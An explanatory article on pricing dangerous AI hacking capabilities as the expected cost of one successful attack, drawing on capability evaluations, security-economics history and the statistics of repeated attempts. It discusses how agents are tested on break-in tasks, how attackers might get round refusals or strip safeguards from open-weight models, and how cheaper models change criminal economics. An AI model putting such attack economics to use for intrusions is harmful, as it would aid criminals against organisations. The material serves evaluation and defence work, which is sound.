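# Measuring dangerous AI capabilities by what one success costs an attacker

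## What does it mean to put a price on a dangerous capability?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help a person cause serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network. Evaluators usually publish the result as a success rate, the share of runs in which the model completes the task. If a model succeeds in 1% of its runs and each run costs $1, an attacker who keeps trying can expect to pay about $100 for one success. Many criminals can afford that, even though the 1% rate makes the model look barely able to do the task. The example comes from *When Success Rates Mislead*, in which Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, proposes that evaluators publish the expected cost of one success as well as the success rate.

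CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington think tank, counts a skill as dangerous only if it materially weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm, however impressive the skill is. Often the constraint is physical. For example, a model can't supply enriched uranium. Hacking has few physical constraints because an attack can run entirely in software. Once a model can do the work, the attacker's main remaining constraint may be the price of inference, which means running a trained model. Providers usually charge for inference by the token, a short piece of text that the model reads or writes.

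### How the tests work

A common hacking test is the capture-the-flag task, which comes from security competitions. The evaluator hides a short string of text, the flag, in a deliberately weak system, and the model must find and exploit the weakness to read the flag. A language model only produces text, so the evaluator puts it in a harness, which is software that runs the model's commands on a computer and sends the output back to the model. The model and harness together are called an agent. A run is one attempt at the task, which ends when the agent reads the flag or reaches a set limit.

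In *Beyond Success Rate*, for example, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested agents on Cybench, a public set of 39 such challenges from four competitions. The agents could use a command line and write Python programs, and they had three guesses at each flag. Each agent tried every challenge three times. The harness stopped any run that exceeded a spending limit, $2.10 for most models, and the researchers counted it as a failure. They reported the dollars spent per solved challenge alongside each success rate, which few evaluators do yet.

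Repetition matters because a model's output varies from run to run on the same task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could take over a simulated company network, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. The model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, a 30% success rate, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Evaluators also use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, which rises with k. At 1% per run, 100 independent runs have roughly a 63% chance of producing at least one success, so the $100 in the opening example is an average, and an unlucky attacker will pay more.

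The limit on each run, or budget cap, affects the success rate more than one might expect. Evaluators cap the agent's turns, tokens, time or spending, mostly to keep tests affordable and comparable. Until late 2025 this did little harm, because most models stopped making progress early. Then AISI and Irregular reran some of their private hacking tasks with much larger caps. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI keeps a cap of 2.5 million tokens for its long-term trend line to compare old models with new ones, and its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that this cap "artificially lowers success rates". Conventions for reporting such limits are still new. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January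 2026 notice from the US standards agency, describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge".

A success rate, then, is always measured at some level of spending, whether or not the evaluator mentions it. METR (2026), a research non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, sorts measures of ability by what the evaluator holds fixed. Evaluators usually fix the spending and report the score, but they can instead fix the score and report the spending needed to reach it. A price per success is a measure of the second kind.

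### Irregular's proposal

Irregular defines the expected cost per success as the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successful runs. The failures count towards the total, since an attacker has to pay for them too. The company gives two results from its own challenges, both for a leading model that it does not name:

| Challenge | Average cost of a run | Success rate | Expected cost per success | Average cost of the successful runs alone |
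|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a misused cryptographic scheme | $3.81 | 1.7% | $224 | $2.87 |
| Lateral movement through a network, with a 1-day exploit | $40.18 | 4.16% | $965 | $7.15 |

Lateral movement means going from one compromised machine to others on the same network. A 1-day is a publicly known weakness that some system owners have not yet fixed. The model's success rate is more than twice as high on the network challenge as on the cryptographic one, but each success on the network challenge costs over four times as much.

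Nearly all of that money is spent on failed runs. An agent stops when it reaches the goal, but a failing one tends to continue until it hits the step limit, which was 1,000 in the network challenge and 100 in the cryptographic one. Counting only the successful network runs would put the price of the attack at $7.15, which is too low by a factor of about 135. The estimates are probably imprecise. A success rate of 4.16% matches one success in 24 runs, and if the count was that small, one more success would have halved the price.

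Irregular argues that evaluators should treat a challenge as "practically solved" when a model rarely succeeds at it but an attacker could still afford enough attempts to get one success. We read low scores as a lack of skill because a person who fails an exam 59 times in 60 lacks the skill, but a model may have the skill and show it only occasionally. An attacker using such a model needs the money for enough runs. The company judges that the attackers it has in mind could afford operations costing $100 or even $1,000, and both of its examples cost less than that.

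Price is a better measure for some attackers than for others. Irregular describes groups without state backing that have many possible targets and need only an occasional success. They can usually try again after a failure, because a failed intrusion often leaves the target unchanged, and they are hard to trace. Defenders must pick out the real threats from a mass of failed attempts and harmless traffic, which may cost them more than the attack costs the attacker. The company grants that the chance of success can matter more than the price for a spy service with one well-guarded target, where a single failed attempt may raise the alarm. Whether a task is "practically solved" therefore depends on the threat model, which describes who might attack, with what resources, against what target and to what end. The test also somewhat overstates what an attacker could do, because a flag immediately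 confirms that an attempt has worked and many test systems have nobody defending them.

Within those bounds, the price reflects differences that a success rate does not. A 5% success rate means $2 per success if a run costs ten cents, and $2,000 if a run costs $100. If a new model were as skilled as the last but a hundred times cheaper to run, an attack that used to cost $100,000 would cost $1,000. The success rate would stay the same, but many more people could afford the attack. Irregular also sees pricing as a better way to choose where a test should stop. Any cap is somewhat arbitrary, but an evaluator can at least base it on what the relevant attackers could spend, with a margin in case they have better tools than the evaluator.

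Tasks that the model never solves need separate treatment, because cost per success can't be calculated without a success. Irregular takes consistent failure as a likely sign of a real limit on the model's ability, one that cheap retries would not overcome. Failure after $10,000 worth of tokens is stronger evidence of such a limit than failure after $2, so the company asks evaluators to state how much they spent before giving up.

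Irregular calls the price a "complementary metric" and would keep success rates, both for telling the public how often a model gets things right and for cases where an attacker cannot risk failing. It also points out that some developers had already begun to publish costs. Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave an average cost per trial for one hacking benchmark, and an update to OpenAI's report on GPT-5.2 gave average costs per success on Irregular's own challenges. The idea of rating security by what an attack costs is older than language models.

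### The cheapest route

Economists of AI arrived at the same ratio with honest work in mind. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, wanted to know when a language model produces correct answers more cheaply than a paid expert does. They treat the model as a producer whose output sometimes fails inspection. If *C* is the expected cost of one attempt at a problem and *R* is the probability that the attempt is correct, the cost-of-pass is

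*v* = *C* / *R*

provided that the attempts are independent of one another. At $1 an attempt and a probability of 0.01, this gives the familiar $100. Irregular's figure is what an evaluator gets by estimating this ratio from a limited number of runs. When *R* is zero the cost-of-pass is infinite, which is the right answer for a model that truly cannot do the task. But a zero in the results is weaker evidence than a true zero, since twenty failures in a row are quite likely even for a model that succeeds one time in a hundred.

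Erol and colleagues then define the frontier cost-of-pass as the lowest cost-of-pass among all available models and a qualified human expert. It measures what a correct answer costs someone who can use any of them. They assume that such experts almost always answer correctly, so they take the expert's cost-of-pass to be the fee. Because the expert is always an option, the frontier is finite even for problems that no model can solve. A new model can lower the frontier but not raise it.

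It is hard to tell from price lists which model will have the lowest cost per correct answer. For adding two-digit numbers, the small model Llama-3.1-8B was about 400 times cheaper per correct answer than OpenAI's o1, whose long chains of reasoning gave no extra benefit. Reasoning did lower the cost on problems from the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. Erol and colleagues put the cost at $14.67 a problem when the choice was between a human expert and the small model GPT-4o mini, and at $2.03 when it was between the expert and the reasoning model o3-mini.

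An attacker can choose the cheapest model that does the job. If a developer tests its own new model and finds that a break-in costs $965, that is the price with that model only, and another model may do it for far less. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares closed models, which people can use only through the developer, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, so that the price of a run is also the price of a success, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, cost $0.28. An estimate for those tasks based on Opus 4.5 alone would now be about 45 times too high.

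When the measure is applied to crime instead of honest work, "available" has to mean available to this attacker. Some models are open only to selected customers, and some refuse. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 of its Cybench runs when Kassianik and colleagues tested it, so its cost-of-pass is infinite for anyone who cannot get round the refusal. The attacker's frontier may also rise when a developer withdraws a closed model or tightens its safeguards. Developers cannot restrict access this way with open weights, as AISI notes, because copies are already out and users can strip the safeguards.

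The human expert also changes, from a paid specialist to a hacker for hire. If a hacker would do for $500 what the model does for $965, the model has not made that break-in any cheaper. Erol and colleagues measure this with what they call the gain, which is the frontier before a model's release minus the frontier after it. The gain comes close to what CSIS wants evaluators to find out, which is how much risk a model adds beyond the tools an attacker already has. But it probably understates the change, because an attacker has to find a willing hacker, and a single hacker cannot work on a thousand targets at once.

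### From prices to thresholds

Developers run these tests largely to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of threshold for making that decision. A capability threshold is a level of ability beyond which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, whatever the model can do. Under American aviation rules, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, a risk threshold might cap the increase, in percentage points, in the chance that cybercriminals use a model to cause a given amount of damage.

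People ultimately care about risk, but estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. Koessler and colleagues therefore advise companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then to rely mainly on the capability thresholds. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that capability thresholds are also the kind developers adopt most often in their safety frameworks.

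Evaluators still have to turn test results into a level of ability, and this step uses the success rate again. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* (2025) describes one method. The evaluator sorts tasks by difficulty, plots the success rate at each level, and finds the difficulty at which the rate drops below a chosen threshold, such as 10%. Under that rule, if the model did only as well at some level as it did on the two challenges in the table, that level would be beyond its ability. Within a year, Irregular was describing those two challenges as practically solved.

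Expected cost per success falls between a measure of capability and a measure of risk. It comes from a capability test, but because it is expressed in money, it can be compared with attackers' budgets to show roughly who could afford the attack. It does not show how many of them would try or how much damage they would do. It is still an open question whether developers and regulators should use it in their thresholds, requiring added safeguards when a break-in costs less than a stated sum rather than when a model passes a certain share of its tests.

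## How did computer security come to measure strength by the attacker's cost?

The idea came to computing from physical security. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight principles for protecting information on shared computers, and two more that analysts of physical security had suggested. One of the two was the work factor, the principle that a designer should compare the cost of getting around a protection with a likely attacker's resources.

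How much protection a password gives depends on the attacker's resources. Saltzer and Schroeder used the example of a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. Someone who types in a guess every ten seconds needs 53 days to try them all, which may be enough protection. A large computer making a million guesses a second, which Saltzer and Schroeder thought possible where industrial or military secrets were at stake, needs less than half a second.

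They also wrote that the work factor applied "only imperfectly" to computers, because the work needed to defeat many protections can't be calculated by counting attempts. No number of attempts will get past a program that checks every request correctly. The attacker has to wait for the hardware to fail or search for a mistake in the code, and how long that will take is very hard to estimate.

Cryptographers can measure a cipher's strength by counting the operations needed to break it. NIST expresses this strength in bits, where *S* bits means that breaking the cipher should take roughly 2^*S* basic operations. Each extra bit doubles the work. A machine making a million guesses a second would need about 10²⁵ years to break a cipher with 128 bits of strength.

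The figure assumes that the attacker uses the best known method. Crypto++'s *Security Level*, a page on a free cryptographic library's wiki, explains that the best known attack on the AES cipher amounts to guessing the key. RSA depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and mathematicians have found much faster ways to factor than trying every divisor, so RSA keys have to be far longer than AES keys for the same strength. A new attack can suddenly lower a cipher's strength even though the cipher hasn't changed. *Security Metrology and the Monty Hall Problem* (Yee, 2001) says that designers use these figures to pick key sizes that make an attack cost more than it could earn, so they have to guess future computing prices.

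### Schechter's cost to break

Stuart Schechter, then at Harvard, wanted a comparable figure for ordinary software. He took strong firewall sales as a sign that people would pay for security, but buyers could not tell which of two complex products was safer. Vendors advertised features such as strong encryption, which their rivals soon copied. Oracle promoted its products as "unbreakable", and people promptly reported new security flaws in them.

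Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, proposed rating a system by its cost to break, "the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability". This is a demanding measure because it depends on the cheapest attacker anywhere, not just the testers the vendor hired. Like the frontier cost-of-pass, it is a minimum, so a price per success measured with a single AI model is only an upper limit on the cost to break.

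Nobody can survey every possible attacker, so Schechter proposed using a market to measure the cost of breaking a product. Suppose a company offers $100 for the first working exploit against a rival's product, and a tester sells it one. A criminal could have bought that exploit from the tester for $100, so the cost of breaking the rival's product is at most $100 and probably less. The company doesn't need the rival's permission to run this test.

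The company needs a lower bound on the cost of breaking its own product. To get one, it offers, say, $250 for every new vulnerability reported, repairs each one, and keeps going until the reports stop. Anyone who could find another flaw for less than $250 would make a profit by reporting it, so if nobody does, the company can claim that breaking its product costs at least $250. Schechter pointed to the company behind the RSA cipher, which offered up to $200,000 to anyone who could break its keys. He thought the offer set a reassuring minimum on the cost of breaking them and may have helped the cipher become an industry standard.

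Once the company has shown that breaking its own product costs at least $250 and breaking its rival's costs at most $100, it can advertise that its product is more secure. The claim holds only until the rival fixes the flaw. Schechter therefore wanted a trusted third party to confirm the purchase and the price without telling the rival what the flaw was, and a confidentiality agreement to stop the tester from reselling it. He did not discuss the rival's customers, who would keep using software with a flaw that another company had paid to keep secret.

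A fixed reward is a wasteful way to get a first estimate. If the company sets it too high, it may pay that price for a long series of flaws that testers could have found for much less. Schechter's solution was to start low and raise the reward until somebody claims it. Ozment, in *Bug Auctions*, writes the reward as

*R* = *R*₀ + *rt*

where *R*₀ is the starting reward, *r* is the rate of increase and *t* is the time since the last claim. Every accepted report sets the reward back to *R*₀.

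Suppose Alice can find a flaw for $150 worth of her time and Bob can find it for $400. Alice can profit once the rising reward passes $150, and she makes more by waiting. But once it passes $400, Bob can profit too and may report first. So the company should end up paying between $150 and $400. That overstates the true cost to break, which is Alice's $150, but it is much better than paying $1,000 because nobody knew what to offer.

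Ozment (2004) points out that this is an auction with many sellers and one buyer, and uses auction theory to refine it. In one example, the reward starts at $100 and grows by $1 an hour (the paper gives the rate as $1 a day, but its calculations use $1 an hour). If nobody claims the reward for 14 days, it reaches $436, and the company can advertise the growing amount as evidence that the product is hard to break.

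### When does an attack pay?

A thief who cares only about money attacks when the expected value of the attack exceeds its cost. Schechter's illustration was that a system which can't be broken for less than $1,000 is strong enough to protect $100. His footnote adds a large condition, that the attacker can't spread the cost over ten or more thefts. Ten thefts of $100 bring in the whole $1,000, and the eleventh is profit. If the same exploit works on *n* targets that each yield *v*, and *C* is the cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit, then the attack pays when

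*nv* > *C*

The condition in the footnote will rarely hold for software that thousands of organisations use. If 10,000 firms each keep $100 behind the same product, and a thief could rob all of them, breaking it has to cost more than $1 million. Ozment likewise concludes that a product with a standing reward is safe only for information worth no more, in total across all customers, than the unclaimed reward. For a popular product, the total will almost certainly be larger. Ozment defends the reward by arguing that thieves have trouble turning access into money, and that the reward is mostly useful for comparing products.

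How many targets can a thief actually rob? In 2003 Schechter and Smith, in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, worked this out for a serial thief, who uses one secret exploit on victim after victim. Each theft brings some expected loot, after allowing for attacks that fail, and carries some expected punishment, which they express as a fine. Each use also has a probability *P* of exposing the exploit, after which the vendor patches the flaw and the spree is over. The exploit is then worth

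*E* = (expected loot − expected fine) / *P*

If *P* is 10%, the thief can expect ten thefts. With $100 of expected loot each time and no risk of a fine, the exploit is worth $1,000, the break-even point in Schechter's footnote. If *P* is only 1%, the exploit is worth $10,000, and a thief can now expect to profit from a system that costs $1,000 to break, although nothing about the system has changed. Doubling the chance of exposure halves what the exploit is worth. Schechter and Smith therefore want victims to share what they learn about attacks. Sharing protects the next victim, and a firm known for it is a less attractive target.

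Other thieves automate the attack and hit many systems at once, before anybody can write a patch. They worry less about exposure than about losing everything, since a single detection may let the police trace them or recover the loot. Suppose each extra target adds a tenth of a percentage point to that risk and holds $100. By Schechter and Smith's formula, the thief does best by attacking about 500 targets, with an even chance of keeping $50,000. The attack is then worth $25,000 on average, and only a cost to break above that would deter it. Defences that differ between organisations raise the added risk per target. If every firm buys the same packaged defence, a thief who gets past it once adds very little risk by attacking the others.

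Simply comparing the loot with the attacker's cost does work for insiders, who typically commit one crime against one employer, but it works badly for terrorists, who gain from the damage even if they steal nothing.

What a price per success means in an AI test depends on what counts as a success. If a success is one break-in at one company, the attacker pays the price again for the next company. If it is a reusable exploit, the attacker can spread the price across all the victims.

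### Bounties, brokers and the trouble with measuring

Many companies, including Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta, now pay outsiders to report vulnerabilities through bug bounties, and firms such as HackerOne run these programmes for smaller clients. In July 2024 Google raised the rewards in its main programme by up to 200%, after more than ten years without much change. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) compared the reports from before and after the increase. Google received more reports of high-value bugs afterwards, partly because experienced researchers turned to more valuable targets and partly because the money attracted skilled newcomers.

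This supports one part of Schechter's theory, that people find more flaws when the price goes up. But his lower bound also requires the reports to stop, and Google's did not. Excluding special events and grants, the programme received reports of 957 distinct vulnerabilities in 2023 and 2024, about 40 a month. The rewards also vary with severity, so they don't give a single price. A bounty like this helps a company repair its products, but it doesn't establish a minimum cost to break them.

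An unclaimed reward would be hard to interpret too. Ozment notes that a vendor won't hear about a flaw if the finder prefers to exploit it, or if the black market pays more than the reward. Suppose someone can find a flaw for $20,000, the vendor offers $50,000 and a broker who supplies attackers offers $500,000. The vendor's reward may go unclaimed for years even though the true cost to break is $20,000. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* says that buyers who want exploits for attack can outspend those who want them for defence. HackerOne sells bounty programmes, so it is not a neutral source, but the argument holds even if only a few buyers are that rich.

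The security specialist Dan Geer suggested in 2014 that the government should buy all vulnerabilities at six-figure prices and pass them to the vendors for repair. Geer recognised that this would work only if vulnerabilities are scarce. If a product has thousands, an attacker can get another for nearly the same price after one is fixed.

Security can also be measured without a market, by timing a team of hired hackers. Yee splits their effort into the hours needed to discover a flaw (*D*), to engineer an attack on it (*E*) and to run the attack (*X*), and explains that the total *D* + *E* + *X* is an awkward measure because it depends on the team's skill and to some extent on luck, and because it changes once somebody has measured it. If discovery takes 300 hours, engineering 50 and running the attack one, the first team needs 351 hours. A second team that knows where the flaw is needs 51,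 and a novice who downloads the finished tool needs one. Even an attacker who learns only that a flaw exists and took 351 hours can infer that the search is worthwhile and that it need not start in the very difficult places.

The owner could keep the results secret, but would then have to leave the flaw in place, because repairing it changes the system that the team measured. After a repair, the relevant cost is that of finding the *next* flaw, and Yee thought that only repeated rounds of testing could show how it relates to the cost of finding the first. Cryptographers have an easier time because a leaked key takes little effort to replace and the new key is as strong as the old one.

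Yee also doubted that any single number could rank systems. A hospital database must above all be available in an emergency, an archive of public records must be accurate, and a list of secret agents must stay secret. A cheap web server that does not keep data confidential could suit the public archive, but its low general security score would probably put buyers off. This objection applies less to the cost to break than to most scores, because one can ask separately what it costs to read the data, alter it or take the system offline. But one system then has several costs to break, so Schechter's simple advertisement no longer works.

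By 2009, the field had many metrics but little agreement on them. Julisch (2009), in *A Unifying Theory of Security Metrics with Applications*, complained that some were percentages, others counts or times, and that many were too vague to calculate. "Time required to break a password", for instance, is meaningless unless one specifies the hardware and software. A cost in dollars has a common unit, but one must still specify the attacker's tools, skill and starting knowledge. Julisch preferred to start from the owner's expected loss, which is the product of the system's value, its vulnerability and the malice of its potential attackers, but conceded that many of the quantities in this model are difficult or impossible to obtain in practice.

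### Do attackers really count the cost?

If attackers care about cost, they should leave most security holes unexploited. Much security advice is instead based on the assumption that an attacker will sooner or later exploit every hole, so organisations are told to patch every severe one. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, modelled an attacker who cares about cost and tested the model on records of real attacks.

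The work-averse attacker model concerns mass attackers, who go after large numbers of ordinary machines. An exploit costs a lot to build but very little to keep using. The income from it shrinks as people patch their machines. If an exploit works at first on a fraction *θ* of *N* machines, and owners patch at rate *λ*, then *Nθe*^(−*λt*) machines are still vulnerable to it after time *t*. The attacker does best to keep using the old exploit until its income has fallen far enough to justify paying for a new one. The attacker should wait longer if a new exploit costs more, and less long if it would reach many machines that the old one cannot. A second exploit for the same version of the same program reaches almost no new machines, so a work-averse attacker should hardly ever build one.

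The records came from Symantec, the antivirus company, and covered more than a million computers for up to three years, ending by July 2013. The researchers paired successive attacks, noted the delay between them, and checked whether the second used the same vulnerability as the first. It usually did, in all four categories of software. Even among pairs of attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% used the same exploit. Allodi and Massacci (2015), in *The Work-Averse Attacker Model*, had earlier estimated from Symantec's data that an exploit stays in use for two years before a new one replaces it. Attackers also favoured vulnerabilities that are easy to exploit reliably.

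The most telling support for the model comes from an apparent exception. Attackers had used two different vulnerabilities in Internet Explorer 7, though under the model they should not have bothered with a second. When the researchers looked up the published exploit code, they found that the two programs were essentially the same, with the parts rearranged and the variables renamed. The second exploit had cost almost nothing to develop, so attackers had no reason to avoid using it.

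The results for server software were mixed, and the model explains only about a tenth of the variation in how many machines the attacks hit. Symantec could record only the attacks that its own products detected. Allodi and colleagues also consider that few exploits may be in use because only a handful of people have the skill to write them, or because attackers struggle to find reliable suppliers. They think the first explanation is unlikely, since many sellers compete in the underground markets, but they can't rule out either. The study leaves aside spies and other patient attackers with a particular target, so its findings don't apply to them.

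Still, the pattern is hard to reconcile with an attacker who exploits everything. The model includes that attacker as the special case where a new exploit costs nothing.

### What happens when exploits get cheaper

Language models may push the cost in that direction. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, describe the criminal's business with one equation:

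value = (profit per exploit × number of victims) − cost of finding the vulnerability and developing the exploit

This is the break-even condition extended to many victims. Its final term hardly depends on how many people use the software, because someone has to take the program apart and understand it whether it has a thousand users or a million. Popular programs are harder to attack because more people have already tested them, but a program with 10,000 users is not a thousand times cheaper to break than one with 10 million. Criminals therefore concentrate on popular software.

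Dividing the cost of developing an exploit by the profit per victim gives the smallest group of users worth attacking. If an exploit costs $1,000 and each victim yields 25 cents, the attacker needs 4,000 victims to break even. If the cost drops to $10, 40 victims are enough. The less popular programs that then become worth attacking are likely to be full of simple flaws, because honest researchers have ignored them too. Small projects rarely pay bounties, and finding a hole in one brings little recognition.

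To see whether this was realistic, Carlini and colleagues picked 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the source code. The model reported flaws in 54 of them. The researchers checked each report by hand and confirmed 19, three of them severe. Running the model cost $270, or $90 for each severe flaw, not counting the human labour. The model could not yet build working exploits for these flaws by itself.

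They judged that the attack would not be profitable at that price. The average bounty for a flaw of this type was $501 at companies with millions of users, so a flaw that exposes a few hundred people should be worth very little. But they expected models to become cheaper, and the experiment used a model from early 2025.

A language model can also raise the profit from each victim. Ransomware usually treats every victim the same way, locking the files and demanding payment, because a criminal can't afford to study each computer. A language model can read the files and look for whatever is most valuable. In a collection of half a million emails from the energy company Enron, a conventional scanning tool found about 300 passwords for $1.50. Language models found more than 600 for $60 to $100. Carlini and colleagues calculated that the extra expense would pay off if a password was worth more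 than 40 cents, assuming that weeding out false alarms cost nothing.

The criminal can still profit if the model occasionally makes mistakes. If 10% of the attempted exploits fail because the model imagined a flaw, the criminal loses roughly 10% of the income. Exploits against obscure software may also stay useful for longer, because often nobody maintains it. Carlini and colleagues wrote to the developers of the extensions in which they had confirmed flaws, and one developer replied and fixed the problem.

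## How many attempts, and how much money, does one success take?

Carlini and colleagues' equation has a single cost for finding a flaw and building the exploit. When a language model does the work, that cost depends partly on luck. One criminal may get a working exploit on the first run, while another using the same model on the same target may pay for two hundred failed runs first. The mathematics of repeated attempts shows how widely the cost varies and how well a short test can measure it.

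The simplest case is a single task on which every run has the same probability of success, *p*, whatever happened in the runs before it. Assume too that the attacker can tell at no cost whether a run has worked. One run fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *k* runs all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the probability of at least one success is

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Let *M* be the mean number of attempts up to and including the first success. The attacker must make at least one attempt. It fails with probability 1 − *p*, and the attacker then needs another *M* attempts on average. So *M* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*M*, which gives *M* = 1/*p*. If an attempt costs *c* on average, a success costs *c*/*p* on average, a ratio that Erol and colleagues call the cost-of-pass.

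### Paying for the failures

Failed runs usually cost more than successful ones, so it helps to separate the two. If a successful run costs *c*ₛ and a failed one *c*ᶠ, the same reasoning gives

mean cost per success = *c*ₛ + *c*ᶠ × (1 − *p*)/*p*

The attacker pays for one success and, on average, for (1 − *p*)/*p* failures. In Irregular's cryptographic challenge, the success rate *p* was 1.7%, the average run cost $3.81 and the average successful run cost $2.87, so a failed run must have cost about $3.83. There were about 58 failures for each success, and they cost $221. Adding the successful run brings the total to $224.

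When *p* is small, failed runs account for nearly all of the cost of a success, so halving the cost of a failed run almost halves the total. An attacker therefore has good reason to abandon runs that look hopeless early, as long as this doesn't cut short too many that would have worked.

People who test optimisation algorithms use the same ratio. These algorithms search for the lowest value of a mathematical function, often by taking random steps, and sometimes get stuck and have to start again. *Switching between Numerical Black-box Optimization Algorithms with Warm-starting Policies* (2022) estimates the work needed by dividing the number of function evaluations in all runs by the number of successful runs. Irregular's measure is the same, but with dollars instead of evaluations.

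*Benchmarking Feature-based Algorithm Selection Systems for Black-box Numerical Optimization* (2021) describes a variant, SP1, which assumes that failed runs cost as much on average as successful ones. This keeps the result from depending on how long the tester lets a failing run continue. But for Irregular's two challenges, SP1 would give $169 and $172 instead of $224 and $965, making them look about equally expensive. An attacker pays the real cost of failed runs, so the ordinary ratio is the better measure here, even though it changes with the limit on each run.

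### An average is not a budget

An attacker with exactly $224 can buy 58 average runs at the cryptographic challenge, and more than a third of the attackers with that budget would end up with nothing. To have a chance *q* of succeeding, an attacker needs to be able to afford

*k* = ln(1 − *q*) / ln(1 − *p*)

attempts, rounded up. At a 1.7% success rate and $3.81 a run, this gives:

| Chance of at least one success | Attempts | Cost |
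|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | $156 |
| 90% | 135 | $514 |
| 95% | 175 | $667 |
| 99% | 269 | $1,025 |

Half of all attackers would succeed for $156 or less, well below the mean, because a few very unlucky attackers pull the mean up. For any small *p*, a 50% chance of success takes a budget of about 0.7 times the mean, a 90% chance about 2.3 times, and a 99% chance about 4.6 times.

An attacker who knows *p* and has already spent $224 without success should expect to spend another $224, because every run has the same chance of success as the first. But if the attacker is unsure of *p*, a long series of failures suggests that the target is harder than average.

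An attacker who sets aside $514 will usually have money left over. If the attacker stops at the first success or after 135 failures, they spend about $202 on average and succeed 90% of the time. Dividing $202 by 0.9 gives the mean of $224 again, as it would for any budget. An attacker with many equally hard targets can therefore plan with the mean. A hundred successes would cost $22,400 on average, and 95% of the time the total would be within about 20% of that. For an attacker who needs one particular break-in, the budget that gives a 90% or 95% chance of success is more informative, and evaluators could easily publish it next to the mean.

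The table assumes that every run costs the average amount, but real runs vary in cost. *COCO* (2016), the documentation of a platform for comparing optimisation algorithms, describes a simulation that accounts for this variation. The tester draws one of the recorded runs at random, notes its cost, puts it back and keeps drawing until a successful run comes up. The total cost of the runs drawn is one simulated cost of a success, and repeating the procedure hundreds or thousands of times shows how these costs are spread. The method needs at least one recorded success, because otherwise the drawing would never end. With only one or two, the results will look precise even though they depend on a very poor estimate of *p*.

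### What a few successes can show

An evaluator doesn't know *p* and has to estimate it from *n* runs with *s* successes. The obvious way to get pass@*k* is to put *s*/*n* into the formula in place of *p*. On average this gives too low an answer. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, used a better estimator, which they took from Chen and colleagues' 2021 work on code-writing models:

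pass@*k* ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *s*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the probability that *k* recorded runs picked at random would all be failures. For example, Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts. There are 252 ways to choose five of those attempts, and 21 of them contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@5 is 92%. With a 30% success rate, the simple formula gives 83%.

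The estimator is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average if the evaluator repeated the whole test many times, but the estimate from a single test can still be far off. For eight attempts, the Mythos estimate is 100% because only seven runs failed, so any eight runs must include a success. The estimator also can't be used for more attempts than the evaluator made, so ten runs give no direct estimate of pass@100.

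A price per success is just as uncertain as the success rate behind it. If a model succeeds once in 100 runs at $1 each, the estimated price is $100, but many other prices are compatible with that result. Most evaluators who publish error bars calculate them using the central limit theorem, under which the average of many observations roughly follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that this method fails with fewer than a few hundred observations. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time.

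The simulations covered success rates from 0 to 100%, but the problem is much worse when successes are rare. If the true rate is 1%, 37% of tests with 100 runs will have no successes. The usual error bar then has zero width, as though the evaluator had proved that the model can't do the task.

Bowyer and colleagues discuss three better methods. For one success in 100 runs at $1, the 95% intervals for the price are:

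| Method | Lowest price | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| Central limit theorem | $34 | none, since the interval includes success rates below zero |
| Clopper–Pearson | $18 | $3,950 |
| Wilson | $18 | $570 |
| Bayesian, with all success rates equally likely beforehand | $19 | $420 |

The Clopper–Pearson interval comes from two exact calculations. If the true rate were above 5.4%, the chance of seeing so few successes would be less than 2.5%, and if it were below 0.025%, the chance of seeing any would be less than 2.5%. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson and Bayesian intervals because Clopper–Pearson intervals tend to be wider than necessary.

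The three methods give upper limits on the attack's cost that differ by a factor of nine, but their lower limits are almost the same. This agreement helps a safety evaluator, who mostly wants to know whether an attack could be cheaper than it looks. With one success in 100 attempts, the real cost could be less than a fifth of the estimate.

The price for Irregular's network challenge is even less certain. If the 4.16% success rate came from one success in 24 runs, the Clopper–Pearson interval for the price is about $160 to $39,000. The natural estimate is still $965, but it isn't reliable evidence that the attack costs more than, say, $500.

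### When every run fails

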